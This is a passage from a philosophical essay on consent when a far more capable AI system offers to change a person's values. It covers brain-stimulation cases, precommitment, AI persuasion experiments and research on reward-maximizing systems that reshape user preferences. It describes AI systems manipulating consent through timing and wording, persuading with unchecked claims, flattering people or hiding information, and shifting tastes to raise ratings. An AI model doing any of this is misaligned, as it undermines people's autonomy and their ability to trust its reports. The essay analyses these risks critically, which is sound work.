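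One might object that no life can be worth 100 on a scale where Ana's present life scores 5. Philosophers often doubt that different selves' scores are comparable at all, and Pettigrew spends a chapter on that problem. Capping the scores would limit how far the system can exploit the rule, but would not stop it. If the cap were 10, the system would make later Ana score her new life at 10, and the rule would still favor the change whenever present Ana's scores had a weight below 5/8. With equal weights, the system could win acceptance for any life that present Ana scored above 0.

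Another reply is to give less weight to a later self whose values differ from Ana's. That seems reasonable, but the system could alter only her concern with work and leave her memories, beliefs and other values alone. The later Ana would then still be very close to the present one by most measures. Her wish for a career might be only one of dozens of values, even if losing it was the reason present Ana objected.

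Pettigrew's rule works better for another of his characters, Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. Police work would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then like the job. The police might be pleased about this, but they can't decide exactly how much she will like the job. When another party can decide that, a high score from the later self mostly measures how effectively that party altered the person's mind.

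The system could also exploit how it describes the offer. Pettigrew admits that his rule can rank the same options differently depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. He therefore wants the description to include everything that any of that person's selves would care about. "Content with caring" doesn't meet that standard, because it doesn't specify whether Ana keeps her wish to work. Ana couldn't write a complete description herself either without knowing what the system might make her care about.

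We could repair the rule by not counting satisfaction that the offering party designed. But then we would need another way to tell designed satisfaction from the kind a person comes to by herself, such as Ammann's test of whether she determined the change and could correct its course. Weighing the earlier self against the later one is a plausible way to handle changes that come about acceptably, but we can't use it to decide which changes those are.

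### A patient asked with his device switched off

Doctors have already had to decide which of a patient's two states should count. Deep brain stimulation sends a current from a device in the chest through electrodes implanted in the brain. It can relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease but sometimes also affects mood and judgment. The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described an extreme case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004).

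Their patient was a 62-year-old man whose stimulation had begun three years earlier. It had made him manic, with chaotic behaviour, megalomania and serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the device, his insight and judgment returned, but his movement became so poor that he was bedridden. No setting gave him both sound judgment and adequate movement. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), who appear to describe the same case, explain that the margin between too little movement and disinhibited behaviour had narrowed as the disease progressed.

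The patient could leave the stimulation off and live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a severe disability, or have it on and live on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors considered him competent without the stimulation, so they asked him to choose while it was off. He chose to have it on, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

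The doctors had the man's permission from when the device was off and the current wasn't distorting his judgment, so they didn't have to rely on the approval he gave while manic. He had lived with the device for three years and knew far more about what he was choosing than Paul's future vampire does. Still, he wasn't deciding from a neutral state, because being bedridden gave him a powerful reason to want the device on again.

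It is harder to know which state should count when the patient is competent in both. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and now bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simpler operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She understands her options equally well either way. Meier and D'Sa want doctors to offer such patients a chance to decide in both states, and they describe five ways to handle a disagreement:

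- Follow the choice she makes in her usual state, although her treatment may change and that state may not remain the usual one.
- Follow her latest choice, as doctors generally do, even if she has spent little time in the state in which she made it.
- Follow her earliest choice, although she made it with the least time to think.
- Record her reasons in one state and show them to her in the other, in the hope that she can reach an agreement with herself.
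- Redesign the treatments until she makes the same choice in both states, if enough real alternatives remain.

Meier and D'Sa don't say which self should decide, since that would require a theory of what makes a preference authentic. Showing Ruth her own reasons seems best when there is time, because she may discover a mistake. But if her preferences with and without stimulation still conflict, she has no neutral state from which to settle the disagreement, because she is always either under stimulation or not.

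This approach is possible only because most effects of the current end within hours of switching it off. Even then, Ruth remembers her time in the other state, and years of stimulation might cause irreversible changes. Similarly, if the system could make Ana content for a week and then restore her present values, she could ask for that and decide with some knowledge of both lives. Her opinion afterward would be much better evidence than the one she held during the week.

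### Gandhi's pills

A person might hope to avoid the approval problem by changing a little at a time and consenting again at each step. Scott Alexander tests that idea in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. In his thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses because he is a pacifist. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by 1 percent. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity.

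The offer then comes again. Perhaps the original Gandhi, after sober thought, would take five pills and stop with 95 percent of his reluctance left. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did. If every Gandhi is comfortable with losing five more points, the one at 95 will go down to 90, the one at 90 to 85, and so on. After a hundred pills he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to murder, which makes him the man he originally refused to become, even though he agreed to every step.

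If Gandhi can foresee all this, he should treat the first pill as a decision about the whole series, and perhaps refuse it. Alexander thinks that would be a pity, since one pill is almost harmless. He suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and set a penalty for passing it. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The Gandhi at 95 percent may want to set a new limit at 90, but he will still be bound by the earlier one.

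The stopping point works because it stays where the original Gandhi put it. Kanwal and Tran's limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences could work the same way, as long as the system always measures from the same starting point. If it measured each shift from the person's current preferences, every pill would fall within the limit, however many Gandhi had already taken. Ana's monthly consent to the headband would fail in the same way.

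A series of small changes can also be a good thing. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything, but wishes he valued it slightly less and frivolity a little more. If he spends time with a friend who has the balance right, his preferences will gradually come to match hers. He knows roughly where he wants to end up, and his present values endorse it. He may later want to go further, and could reasonably do so if he came to that wish in ordinary life with his judgment intact, whereas Gandhi wants a sixth pill because of the first five.

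### Binding one's later self

Gandhi's arrangement with his friend is a precommitment, a binding instruction about how to treat him later, even if he then objects. Derek Parfit gave a well-known example of a precommitment in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973).

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that *I* cease to exist." In middle age he loses them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

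Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the other party from it. An exception is when something clouds his judgment, as when a smoker who made you promise to withhold cigarettes begs for one. The middle-aged Russian is clear-headed, but his wife may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and thinks only he could release her. Parfit thinks her view makes sense if a person's survival consists in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, we may speak of a later self, much as historians speak of a new nation after a conquest.

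Beck replies in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) that this reasoning undermines the young man's plan. On Parfit's account, a promise binds only the self who makes it. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away land that the later self would inherit. The wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. The husband also keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, which should give him at least some power to release her from it.

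Beck's objection creates a dilemma for Ana. Suppose she accepts the system's offer but tells her brother to have the change reversed if she ever stops wanting to work. If the altered Ana counts as the same person, she can cancel the instruction, as capable people generally can. If she counts as someone else, it is unclear what right the present Ana has to give orders about that person's brain. The idea of successive selves explains why losing one's values can feel like dying, but it doesn't give the earlier self authority over the later one.

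The same question arises in medicine with advance directives, in which people specify how doctors should treat them if they lose capacity. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if she had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. Dworkin distinguished people's interest in having pleasant experiences from their interest in living up to their own view of a good life. Margo could still enjoy things, but he thought she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole. He concluded that doctors should follow her earlier directive, even if she would die while still happy.

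The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejected this in 1995. She argued that many people care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin supposed, and that people who sign directives may know little about what dementia will be like for them. This second point resembles Paul's argument about vampires. Dresser thought doctors should give more attention to the patient in front of them, who seems to enjoy her life. Agnieszka Jaworska's work also challenges Dworkin's view, because if many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still value things, then they have interests beyond pleasure.

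Dworkin's argument is most persuasive when the later self can't form a view of her own. It does little to help Ana, because her altered self could reason as well as before and would have a considered view of her life. As Meier and D'Sa explain, the law in England and Wales gives priority to a capable patient's most recent decision. An advance directive would therefore stop protecting Ana's present values as soon as she lost them, unless a court found that the change had also taken away her capacity.

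### A guardian for one's mind

John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age* describes a stronger form of precommitment. People in its future society can easily have their minds altered, and some sign "Werewolf Contracts" that let a guardian use force to stop them from becoming addicted or making other harmful changes to themselves. The economist James Miller defended such contracts in an online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued that offering people dangerous powers doesn't always help them.

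Miller's main argument was that his own rationality varies. If he lives long enough, he will almost certainly have an hour when he thinks much less clearly than he does today, and if he could alter his mind then, he could do himself great harm. He would give up some freedom to prevent this. He preferred a guardian to a list of forbidden changes because nobody can list every bad state in advance, whereas a guardian can judge each situation as it arises.

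Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one. He accepted that the two may share interests, but doubted that the past self is in a better position to know. He asked whether a Christian could sign a contract allowing the Church to convert him back if he ever lost his faith. If we would refuse to enforce that contract, he argued, we must already have some idea of which states of mind are bad, so why not forbid those states directly? Miller answered that there are too many combinations of minds and circumstances to specify in advance.

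Miller is convincing about temporary lapses. A man who is drunk or manic for an evening will probably be grateful to his guardian the next morning, and his gratitude will count because the guardian didn't implant it. The Christian's contract is different, since he might lose his faith after years of careful thought. A guardian who converted him back would produce a man who approved of the conversion, which raises the approval problem again. Guardianship is therefore easier to justify when it delays a change or lets a lapse pass than when it alters the person someone has become.

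To protect Ana, a change would have to wear off whatever she said while altered, so that she could decide with her present values whether to repeat it. It wouldn't be enough for the change to expire unless she confirmed it, because the altered Ana would happily confirm. Computers use that safeguard for screen settings, returning to the old resolution after a few seconds without confirmation, because the user may no longer be able to see anything.

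Altered Ana might protest near the end of the week. If her contentment came from a fixed dose that wore off, nobody would have to do anything more to her brain, and present Ana would only have declined to authorize more than a week. If the change lasted until someone removed it, her brother would be asking for an operation on a capable woman who refused it. Altered Ana would have the same right against interference that Ana has now, so Ana would do better to insist beforehand on a change that ends by itself.

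## Offers from a party far more capable than the person

Ana could insist on a change that wears off by itself, but the system might know how to talk her out of insisting. It might know, before it said anything, whether she would accept its offer. A predictable choice can still be free. Her brother could probably predict that she would refuse to put their father in a home, and the refusal would still be her own. Prediction becomes a problem when a party uses it to decide when and how to ask. If Ana would say no on an ordinary morning but yes after a bad Sunday with her father, the system can get a yes by waiting for one.

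A more capable party may also control things the person needs. The Wayne County Circuit Court considered consent under that kind of power in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973).

### A detained man agrees to brain surgery

The man, whom the court called John Doe, had spent more than 17 years in a Michigan state hospital. He was charged with murdering and raping a student nurse but never stood trial. In 1955 a county court committed him as a "criminal sexual psychopath". In 1972 two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, planned a study of 24 such patients to learn whether aggression responded better to surgery on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, or to a drug that acts on male hormones. Doe was the only suitable patient they could find for the surgery.

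He signed a consent form saying that surgeons would put fine wires into his brain, look for an abnormality, and destroy or remove the tissue responsible. It listed risks including paralysis and death. One committee approved the science, and another, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, approved the consent. But the form didn't mention flattened emotions or apathy, which the court later listed among the effects of such operations. It also didn't mention that Vernon Mark, a leading advocate of brain surgery for violent patients, had told Rodin that doctors had no ethical right to operate in this way on people without epilepsy.

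Shortly before the operation, a man named Kaimowitz alerted a newspaper and sued on Doe's behalf. The state stopped the funding and the doctors dropped the study. The court found Doe's detention unconstitutional and ordered his release, but still considered whether a patient held against his will could validly consent to experimental brain surgery meant to improve his behaviour. It concluded that he could not, because his consent would not be competent, informed or voluntary.

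The court accepted that a patient like Doe might be intelligent enough to follow an explanation, but it thought confinement weakened his competence to decide, because the staff of an institution make most decisions for the people in it. Doe testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he preferred. The court also found that knowledgeable consent was "literally impossible" because doctors themselves understood so little about the surgery.

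On voluntariness, the court noted that detained patients want above all to be free, and that their release may depend on pleasing the people who ask for their consent. The staff also controlled smaller things, such as whether Doe could have a lamp in his room or go for a picnic with his family. He had agreed partly to show that he was a cooperative patient, and nobody had to threaten him. Andrew Watson, a psychiatrist who testified, preferred the word "pressure" to "coercion", because "coercion" suggests that someone is applying it deliberately.

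The doctors' lawyer argued that a competent doctor can get almost any patient to agree to almost anything, so Doe's consent was no worse than other people's. The court replied that ordinary patients can consent to ordinary surgery, and that if the lawyer were right, detained patients would be even less able to consent. The defendants also cited letters from 13 other patients who didn't want to take part as evidence that patients could refuse. But nobody had shown that the doctors ever tried to get those patients to agree.

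While waiting for the operation, Doe said he would want it even if he weren't confined, as long as tests showed it would help. Once free, he withdrew his consent. The court invited readers to compare the two positions, which suggest that confinement had influenced him more than he realized, although he may also have learned more about the surgery during the case.

The court allowed that detained patients could consent to established brain surgery, and perhaps to this operation too if it stopped being experimental, so it didn't hold that unequal power always invalidates consent. It demanded more of consent for an experimental, dangerous and intrusive procedure than for removing an appendix. It also gave constitutional reasons that don't depend on the quality of the consent. It held that freedom of speech must protect the ability to generate ideas, which this surgery could damage. *Kaimowitz*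 was only a trial court's decision, but a California appeal court later called it "instructive and persuasive" in *Aden v. Younger*.

Ana isn't confined, so she has no release to gain by saying yes. If the system also ran her father's care, she might worry about offending it. Guaranteeing his care regardless of her answer could remove that worry, but not the difference in ability between her and the system. The court observed that detained patients can't reason as equals with their doctors about whether to have the surgery. Ana would be even less able to reason as an equal with the system than Doe was with Rodin, and the change it offers her is more experimental.

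### Powers that arrive too soon

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Devil's Offers* (2008) considers a party that wishes people well and needs nothing from them, whereas Rodin and Gottlieb needed a subject for their study. It starts with a scene from *The Golden Age*, the novel with the guardian contracts. Phaethon is about to come of age and gain the use of machines far more intelligent than he is. His father warns him that he will be tempted to cut out his human weaknesses by sudden mental surgery or to indulge them. If he wrecks his mind in one rash moment, nobody may repair it against his will, because this society lets free people harm themselves. Yudkowsky sees this as the great flaw in an otherwise attractive future, since the machines keep offering temptations to people who would be in much less danger on their own.

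His argument comes to this:

1. People misjudge some powers in predictable ways, and they are poor judges of their own decision-making.
2. A superintelligence, a hypothetical system much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, could foresee which offers would lead a person into such a mistake.
3. Whoever puts an option in front of a person is answerable for doing so, even if the person then chooses it freely.
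4. So there are some offers that a benevolent superintelligence should not make.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with psychological research on biased judgment and the example of an acquaintance who drives across the country because flying scares him. Flying is safer, but the man feels safer when he is at the wheel. People may feel the same about a future full of dangerous options because they imagine they will decline the bad ones.

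The third premise is the most contestable, and Yudkowsky supports it mainly by distinguishing powers that people grow into from powers that someone hands them. Suppose nobody could buy a change to their own brain, and anyone who wanted one had to study neuroscience until they could make it themselves. The work would keep most people from doing anything rash, and those who finished might have become wise enough not to want to. Taking away a power that someone had earned this way would be a serious interference, but declining to give it to a beginner is much easier to justify. Yudkowsky places buying such a power in a market somewhere in between. He also notes that nobody calls gravity a tyrant for not offering to let them float off into space. People can build a spaceship if they work at it, and the world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could make one out of string and cardboard.

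This distinction works better for Phaethon than for Ana. She would need years to learn enough neuroscience, her father might be dead by then, and her studies wouldn't teach her how much a career should matter to her. In the discussion of the essay, one reader objected that being able to recreate a power is a weak sign that someone will use it well. That seems right, since a brilliant neuroscientist can be reckless. But people who grow into a power usually get practice with weaker versions of it and time to see how those versions affect them. The system's offer would give Ana neither the practice nor the time, unless it let her begin with something small and temporary.

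### Offers that harm people who choose well

Yudkowsky's argument depends on people making mistakes. In *Is more choice better than less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo) argued that some options can make a person worse off even if she never chooses wrongly. He rejected the assumption, described in Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, that because nobody has to take an extra option, having it can't hurt those who don't want it and will benefit those who do.

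Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, retells Dworkin's example of a night cashier in a convenience store who doesn't want to be able to open the safe. If a robber pointed a gun at him, opening it would be the right choice, but robbers would have no reason to pick on him if he couldn't open it. He would therefore be better off without the option.

Velleman adds that an offer removes the possibility of keeping things as they are without having chosen to. If I invite you to dinner, you can accept or refuse, but you can no longer be absent simply because nobody asked you. Offers also convey opinions. A teacher who offers a student extra lessons implies that the student is falling behind, and the student may lose so much confidence that he ends up needing them.

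Velleman applies this to euthanasia, which he thinks doctors should sometimes provide. Sick people ordinarily don't have to explain why they are still alive. If the law gave them a right to die on request, their families might begin to see survival as the patient's choice and expect her to justify it. A patient who thinks her life worth living could then reasonably decide to die, because she would otherwise lose the respect of the people who make it worth living. Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic, since he assumes that patients choose perfectly and objects to the harm that other people do by giving them the choice. He would at most permit doctors to offer euthanasia, without giving patients a right to it, because no general rule could pick out the patients whom the offer would harm.

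Technology can create a choice without anyone meaning to offer it. Pomona College describes another of Dworkin's cases, in which prenatal tests and legal abortion make having a child with Down's syndrome more a matter of choice. On Velleman's reasoning, other people may then start asking parents to justify having the child.

The same thing could happen to Ana. At present she just resents her situation, but after the offer, continuing to resent it would be her decision. Her brother, who never helps, could tell her to have it fixed if it bothers her so much, and her father might wonder why she won't. She might sensibly accept to end these conversations and still wish the system had never spoken to her. A private offer would spare her the family's reproaches, but she would still learn that the system considered her resentment a fault worth removing. Asking first whether she wanted to hear about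 a possible treatment wouldn't help much, because she could guess what it was for.

None of this counts against choice in general. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, rejects the idea that more choice is valuable only up to a point. Someone could agree with Schmidt and still think Ana is better off without this offer.

### Guardians, textbooks and waiting periods

If a superintelligence decides which offers people can handle, it begins to look like their guardian. One reader of *Devil's Offers* asked why anyone should try to work out what such a system would choose if the answer to every disagreement was that it knew better. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence that cared about people might well be a better judge of who should decide, though he warns against trusting every agent that claims to be trustworthy. His comparison with gravity doesn't answer the objection, because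 gravity treats everyone alike and nobody controls it, whereas a system that screened Ana's options would make a decision about her that she might never hear about.

The objection is weaker if the system only declines to make an offer, because Ana keeps every option she had before. Yudkowsky goes further, suggesting that a single power in charge of the world might be justified in banning standard textbooks in certain fields so that people had to make the discoveries themselves. A ban would take away something people already have, so it would need a much better justification than declining to make an offer does.

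Banning textbooks might also cause the accidents the ban was meant to prevent. Another reader pointed out that people without textbooks would have to learn from their own mistakes instead of other people's, and would be making those mistakes on their own brains. It is also easier to learn how to make a change than how to fix one that has gone wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that the complaint was fair. He explained that he was used to AI research, where people who don't know enough usually fail to produce anything and so hurt nobody, whereas someone who understands very little about brains can still do a great deal of damage. This seems a decisive objection to banning textbooks, but it doesn't require anyone to offer the procedure. The system could refuse to alter Ana and still tell her everything it knew about the risks.

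Another reader proposed a delay in which anyone who wanted such a change would have to consider it for ten hours, or even a tenth of their life, without once changing their mind. Yudkowsky worried that if people could override the rules, someone might ignore a warning, planning to try the change for a while and then go back. That plan fails if the change removes the wish to go back. A delay before the change avoids this problem because the person decides while they still have their old values.

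A waiting period would have protected Phaethon from the rash moment his father feared. It would help Ana less if her mistake was a lasting one, such as believing that she could never get help with her father. It would also do little if the system talked to her every day while she waited. And it wouldn't undo the harm Velleman describes, because her brother would have longer to ask what she was waiting for. People could avoid some of that harm by telling the system in advance which kinds of offer they never want to receive. Ana could do this before anyone had a particular change in mind for her, and her brother couldn't blame her for turning down an offer the system never made.

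### How far AI systems can already move people

How much protection people need depends partly on how persuasive the other party is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a human. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

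| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human debaters included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had each spent about eight paid hours researching them, but the AI systems were more persuasive. Among participants who opposed a position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

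The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

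Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more factual claims, about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. The groups that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The proportion of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other party had lied.

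In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children did not give the charity a detectably larger share of a new bonus.

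These results don't show that an AI system can change what people value. Someone can change her mind about a policy because she has heard new facts about its effects, while still caring about the same things. People who gave 20 pence more to Save the Children presumably already thought children's lives mattered, and the AI told them what their money could achieve. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger. An AI system that had talked to Ana every day for years would have far more opportunity to affect what she cares about, but this study didn't test one.

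For consent, though, a brief persuasive effect may be enough. A system doesn't have to change Ana's values by talking to her if it can persuade her to accept a procedure that changes them. She would only have to stay persuaded until the procedure began, and it wouldn't help her if she no longer found the argument convincing months later.

The fading gives some support to a waiting period, as long as the system doesn't talk to Ana while she waits. But the researchers took no measurements between the end of the conversation and the follow-up months later, so their results don't show whether a week would be long enough.

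### What disclosure can achieve

A common remedy for an unequal negotiation is to make the stronger side reveal what it knows. The system could start by telling Ana that it is an AI. This is fair, but it may not protect her much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

Requiring everything the system said to be true would help more. Someone other than Ana would have to check, because people are bad at detecting false claims. But the system could still choose which truths to tell and how to phrase them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 accurate and equally complete ways to describe the offer, and that Ana would accept after reading any of 8 of them and refuse after reading any of the other 92. A clinic that picked a description at random would get a yes 8 percent of the time. A system that could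 predict her answers would pick one of the 8 and get a yes every time. An inspector would find nothing false in the description, but Ana's agreement would show only that some accurate description could persuade her.

A surgeon can't predict how a particular patient would respond to each of a hundred descriptions of an operation, and she can offset the effect of her wording by giving both the survival rate and the death rate. The system could do something similar by telling Ana that she would have refused after 92 of the 100 descriptions. That might be the most useful thing she could learn about the offer. But she couldn't check the figure, and the system would also choose how to word this disclosure.

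Rules could instead take the choice of wording away from the system. Independent doctors could write one description for everybody, although it would leave out whatever was special about Ana's situation. Or the rules could require the system to use the accurate description most likely to make her refuse. If she still said yes, her agreement wouldn't have depended on flattering wording. This second requirement would be too strict for ordinary medicine, because a vivid, accurate account of an appendectomy would frighten some people away from an operation they need. It makes more sense for an irreversible change to someone's values, just as the Wayne County Circuit Court demanded more of consent to experimental brain surgery than of consent to removing an appendix.

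The rules could also limit how much the system wrote and how fast. Judging by the experiments, it would then be roughly as persuasive as a coached elite debater, who could still shift opinions by nearly ten points in a quarter of an hour. Ana would have less to fear from a persuasive system if it had no reason to prefer that she agree, but that depends on its motives and duties, which disclosure alone can't guarantee.

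## What would make the offering party worth trusting

Even with rules about wording and speed, Ana couldn't check most of what the system told her. She can't examine the tissue it would alter or test its forecast of how she will feel in ten years. Patients depend on surgeons in a similar way, though other surgeons can judge a surgeon's work. If Ana accepts the offer, her consent will rest largely on trust, so it matters whether the system is trustworthy.

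The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is an attitude towards another party, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that party. A patient can trust a charming quack and distrust a brusque surgeon who is right. O'Neill therefore doubts that more trust is a sensible goal, since more trust in the quack would only hurt people. A system that can out-argue elite debaters could probably win Ana's trust without deserving it.

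O'Neill usually looks for competence, honesty and reliability. When a party proposes to change someone's mind, its reliability depends on both its aims and its ability to stay around, which can fail separately. Ana therefore has four things to ask about:

- Competence: can the system remove her resentment without altering anything else?
- Honesty: does it tell her what it knows, and admit where it is guessing?
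- Aims: is it working towards something she cares about?
- Staying power: will anyone be able and obliged to help her after the change?

A track record is good evidence of a party's competence and honesty, but nobody has accepted this offer before, so there is no record of how this one turns out. The party's aims are harder to judge, because a system can have the wrong aims even if its designers only wanted it to keep people satisfied.

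### How pleasing people can lead to changing them

Suppose Tom, a customer of a video service, likes documentaries. He rates his viewing each week, and the service's AI system tries to earn the highest total rating over ten weeks. It can keep showing him documentaries, which he rates at 6 each week. Or it can spend the first week pushing videos of celebrities quarrelling. He rates that week at 2, but he comes to like the videos and rates every later week at 9.

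| | Week 1 | Each later week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Quarrels, by the tastes Tom has each week | 2 | 9 | 83 |
| Quarrels, by Tom's original tastes | 2 | 3 | 29 |

The system earns 23 extra points by turning Tom into someone easier to please, although the Tom who signed up would think he had lost 31. This can happen without anyone at the service intending it, and even though Tom's ratings are sincere, if the system plans far enough ahead. Changing his tastes would earn 11 points instead of 12 over two weeks, but 20 instead of 18 over three, so a system that planned only two weeks ahead would leave them alone.

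Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They begin with a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making. At each step *t*, a system in situation *s*ₜ takes an action *a*ₜ, which leads to a new situation, and a reward function *R* scores the result. The standard model has one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score differently under different θ.

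Tom's 83 is what they call the real-time reward, the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) over all the steps, using the θ he has at each step. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time implicitly optimize for this total, because a click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this incentive must appear. It covers a person with two possible sets of preferences, a system whose actions have deterministic effects, and a change of preferences that can't be undone. Suppose the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than without it. Then, if it plans far enough ahead, every course of action that maximizes the real-time reward will change the person. In Tom's case, the weekly reward is 9 after the change and 6 without it. Even if he were so miserable in the first week that he rated it at −1,000,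 a system that planned for 337 weeks or more would still earn more by changing him.

Making systems plan only a step ahead would not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it brings immediate rewards. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that ignores later effects has an incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

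### Eight ways to score a changing person

A designer could try to remove the incentive by choosing more carefully whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each specifying what a system should maximize when a person's preferences can change.

| Notion | Preferences that score each step | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | It rewards making her easier to please |
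| Final reward | Those she has at the end | It ignores every objection she had earlier |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | It can trap her in them, or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would probably have had by then without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at that step, as long as they develop as they would have without the system | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
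| Myopic reward | Those she has at that step, with no thought for later ones | It allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, none of which may rate the system as worse than inaction | It may permit only inaction |

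The final reward has some appeal because people often judge things better in hindsight, but it can favor changing Tom. If his new tastes rated even the first week of quarrels at 9, the final reward for changing him would be 90, compared with 60 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues liken the final reward to a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the developers reward the kind they prefer. A chatbot can do well in these comparisons by flattering people or hiding information from them.

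The initial reward gives the right answer for Tom, since 60 is greater than 29. It does worse for Bob, one of the paper's invented people, if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. The system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would draw him back in. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system serving that ambition would encourage him to become one. He would come to hate the life, but the system would keep him at it to serve an ambition he no longer had.

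ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires the system's conduct to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the options that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve by any set of preferences without making it worse by another. This would rule out changing Tom, but it might also rule out the documentaries. Suppose that without the service he would read in the evenings, which both the original Tom and the quarrel-loving Tom would rate at 5 a week. If the quarrel-loving Tom would rate documentaries at 4, ten weeks of them would score 40 by his tastes, while reading would score 50. The preferences of a Tom who doesn't exist, and whom only the system could create, could therefore block something the actual Tom enjoys.

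Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion of AI alignment they compare either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too risk-averse. The problem arises when no single course of action is best by all the preferences a person could have. A rule must then either favor some of those preferences, which can reward the system for producing them, or allow only actions that are acceptable under all of them, and there may be none.

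You also can't tell from the numbers which changes are good. Suppose Tom's 2 was for a dull first week of piano lessons, and his 9s were for playing an instrument he had grown to love. The table would look the same, but most people would be glad for him. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling one of their examples so that the influence seems welcome. The scores leave out how the change came about, which Ammann's test of legitimacy examines.

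Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change, and a real system's ignorance would make matters worse. But the result may look bleaker than it is because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, their reward functions can't directly express meta-preferences, so Tom can't tell the system that he would rather it left his tastes alone. Asking him first, as Ashton and Franklin suggest, would give the system better evidence than any of these scores, unless it had already shaped his answer.

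### The standards of a good assistant

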